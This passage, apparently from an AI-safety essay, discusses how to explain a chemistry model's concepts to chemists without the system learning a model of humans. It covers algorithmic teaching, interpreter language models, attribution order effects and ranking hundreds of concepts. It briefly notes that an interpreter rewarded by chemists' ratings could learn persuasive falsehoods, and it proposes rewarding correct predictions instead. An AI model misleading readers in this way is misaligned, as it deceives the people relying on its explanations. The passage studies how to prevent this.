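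Choosing examples to suit a particular chemist would require a model of that chemist, but a program could choose the examples that another chemistry network learns from fastest. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* that some safety methods could replace human feedback with a purely algorithmic system in this way. The student network would need a different design from the original, or it might learn the same things easily for reasons that don't apply to people.

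### An outside interpreter

Teaching with examples is slow, and some concepts are easier to grasp from a written description. A separate language model could write the description, as one did for unfamiliar features in the protein network ESM-2. This would keep the model of people out of the chemistry system.

Researchers at OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One model described what made a neuron respond, then a model that saw only the description predicted the neuron's responses to new text. Of about 307,000 neurons in an older network, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, but the scoring would still have the problem shown by the "lack" example, because a machine reads the descriptions.

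Human readers can take the machine's place. The interpreter writes a description of a property, a chemist uses it to predict which new compounds have that property, and her predictions are compared with the system's own value for each compound. To test whether the concept is also useful in chemistry, she can use it to predict yields and then measure them.

A human model could do the most damage when the interpreter gets feedback on its descriptions. Ratings from chemists would reward the interpreter for sounding right, so developers could instead reward it when the chemists make correct predictions. The interpreter would still learn something about its readers, such as which words they misunderstand. But it would get no reward for a persuasive falsehood that led them to wrong predictions, at least among the compounds they tested.

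The chemists can unintentionally undo this if they keep replacing the interpreter until they get one whose explanations they like. A fixed set of test compounds would show whether accuracy was falling.

### Three concepts or three hundred

Even if the system and the chemists shared every concept exactly and had the correct words for them, those concepts wouldn't determine the output's length, order or emphasis.

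Suppose a catalyst's yield depends on three properties: whether it is a strong acid, whether it is compact enough to reach the part of the molecule that reacts, and whether it tolerates water. A catalyst with none of these properties yields 10 percent. Strength alone adds nothing, because a bulky acid never reaches the part that reacts. Compactness alone raises the yield to 20 percent, and strength and compactness together raise it to 70. Water tolerance adds 10 points in every case, so a catalyst with all three properties yields 80 percent.

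| Order of explanation | Credit to strength | Credit to compactness | Credit to water tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, compactness, water | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Compactness, strength, water | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Average over all orders | 25 | 35 | 10 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, but a chemist who reads the first might ignore strength, while one who reads the second might put all her effort into it. The average treats the properties evenly but hides the fact she most needs, that strength does nothing without compactness. This is a small problem with three concepts, because the system can print the yields for all eight combinations and she can see the pattern herself.

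Three hundred concepts form 44,850 pairs that might interact in the same way, too many for anyone to read. Even without interactions, reading the list takes 50 minutes at ten seconds per concept. Whether a shorter list would be enough depends on the subject. If all the concepts account for equal shares of the differences in yield, the top ten cover about 3 percent. If the shares fall off with the square of the rank, so that the second concept accounts for a quarter as much as the first and the third for a ninth, the top three cover 83 percent and the top ten cover 94 percent.

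A ranking of this kind needs no information about people, but it can leave out what a reader cares about. For example, the 200th concept might be that the compound releases a toxic gas above 80 degrees. This has almost no effect on the yield in a laboratory at room temperature, so it ranks near the bottom, but an engineer planning a factory would want to read it first. The ranking can't reflect this unless someone tells the system what the compound is for.

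New words could shorten the list if some concepts regularly occur together. If describing a bundle of thirty concepts takes five minutes and learning a word for it takes an hour, the word saves time after twelve uses. A word is therefore worth coining for a bundle that appears in hundreds of compounds, but not for one that appears in two.

The chemists can also choose the emphasis themselves by asking questions. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach in chess, where a player could try her own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. The engineer could ask for the same prediction at 100 degrees, and the gas would move up the list, but she would have to think of the question. For common concerns, the chemists can write a standard form with entries for heat, toxicity, cost and equipment, and require the system to fill it in for every compound. The form contains some information about what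 people care about, but the chemists would write it only once, and the system would learn nothing from it about how to persuade readers as long as nobody trained it on their reactions to the form.
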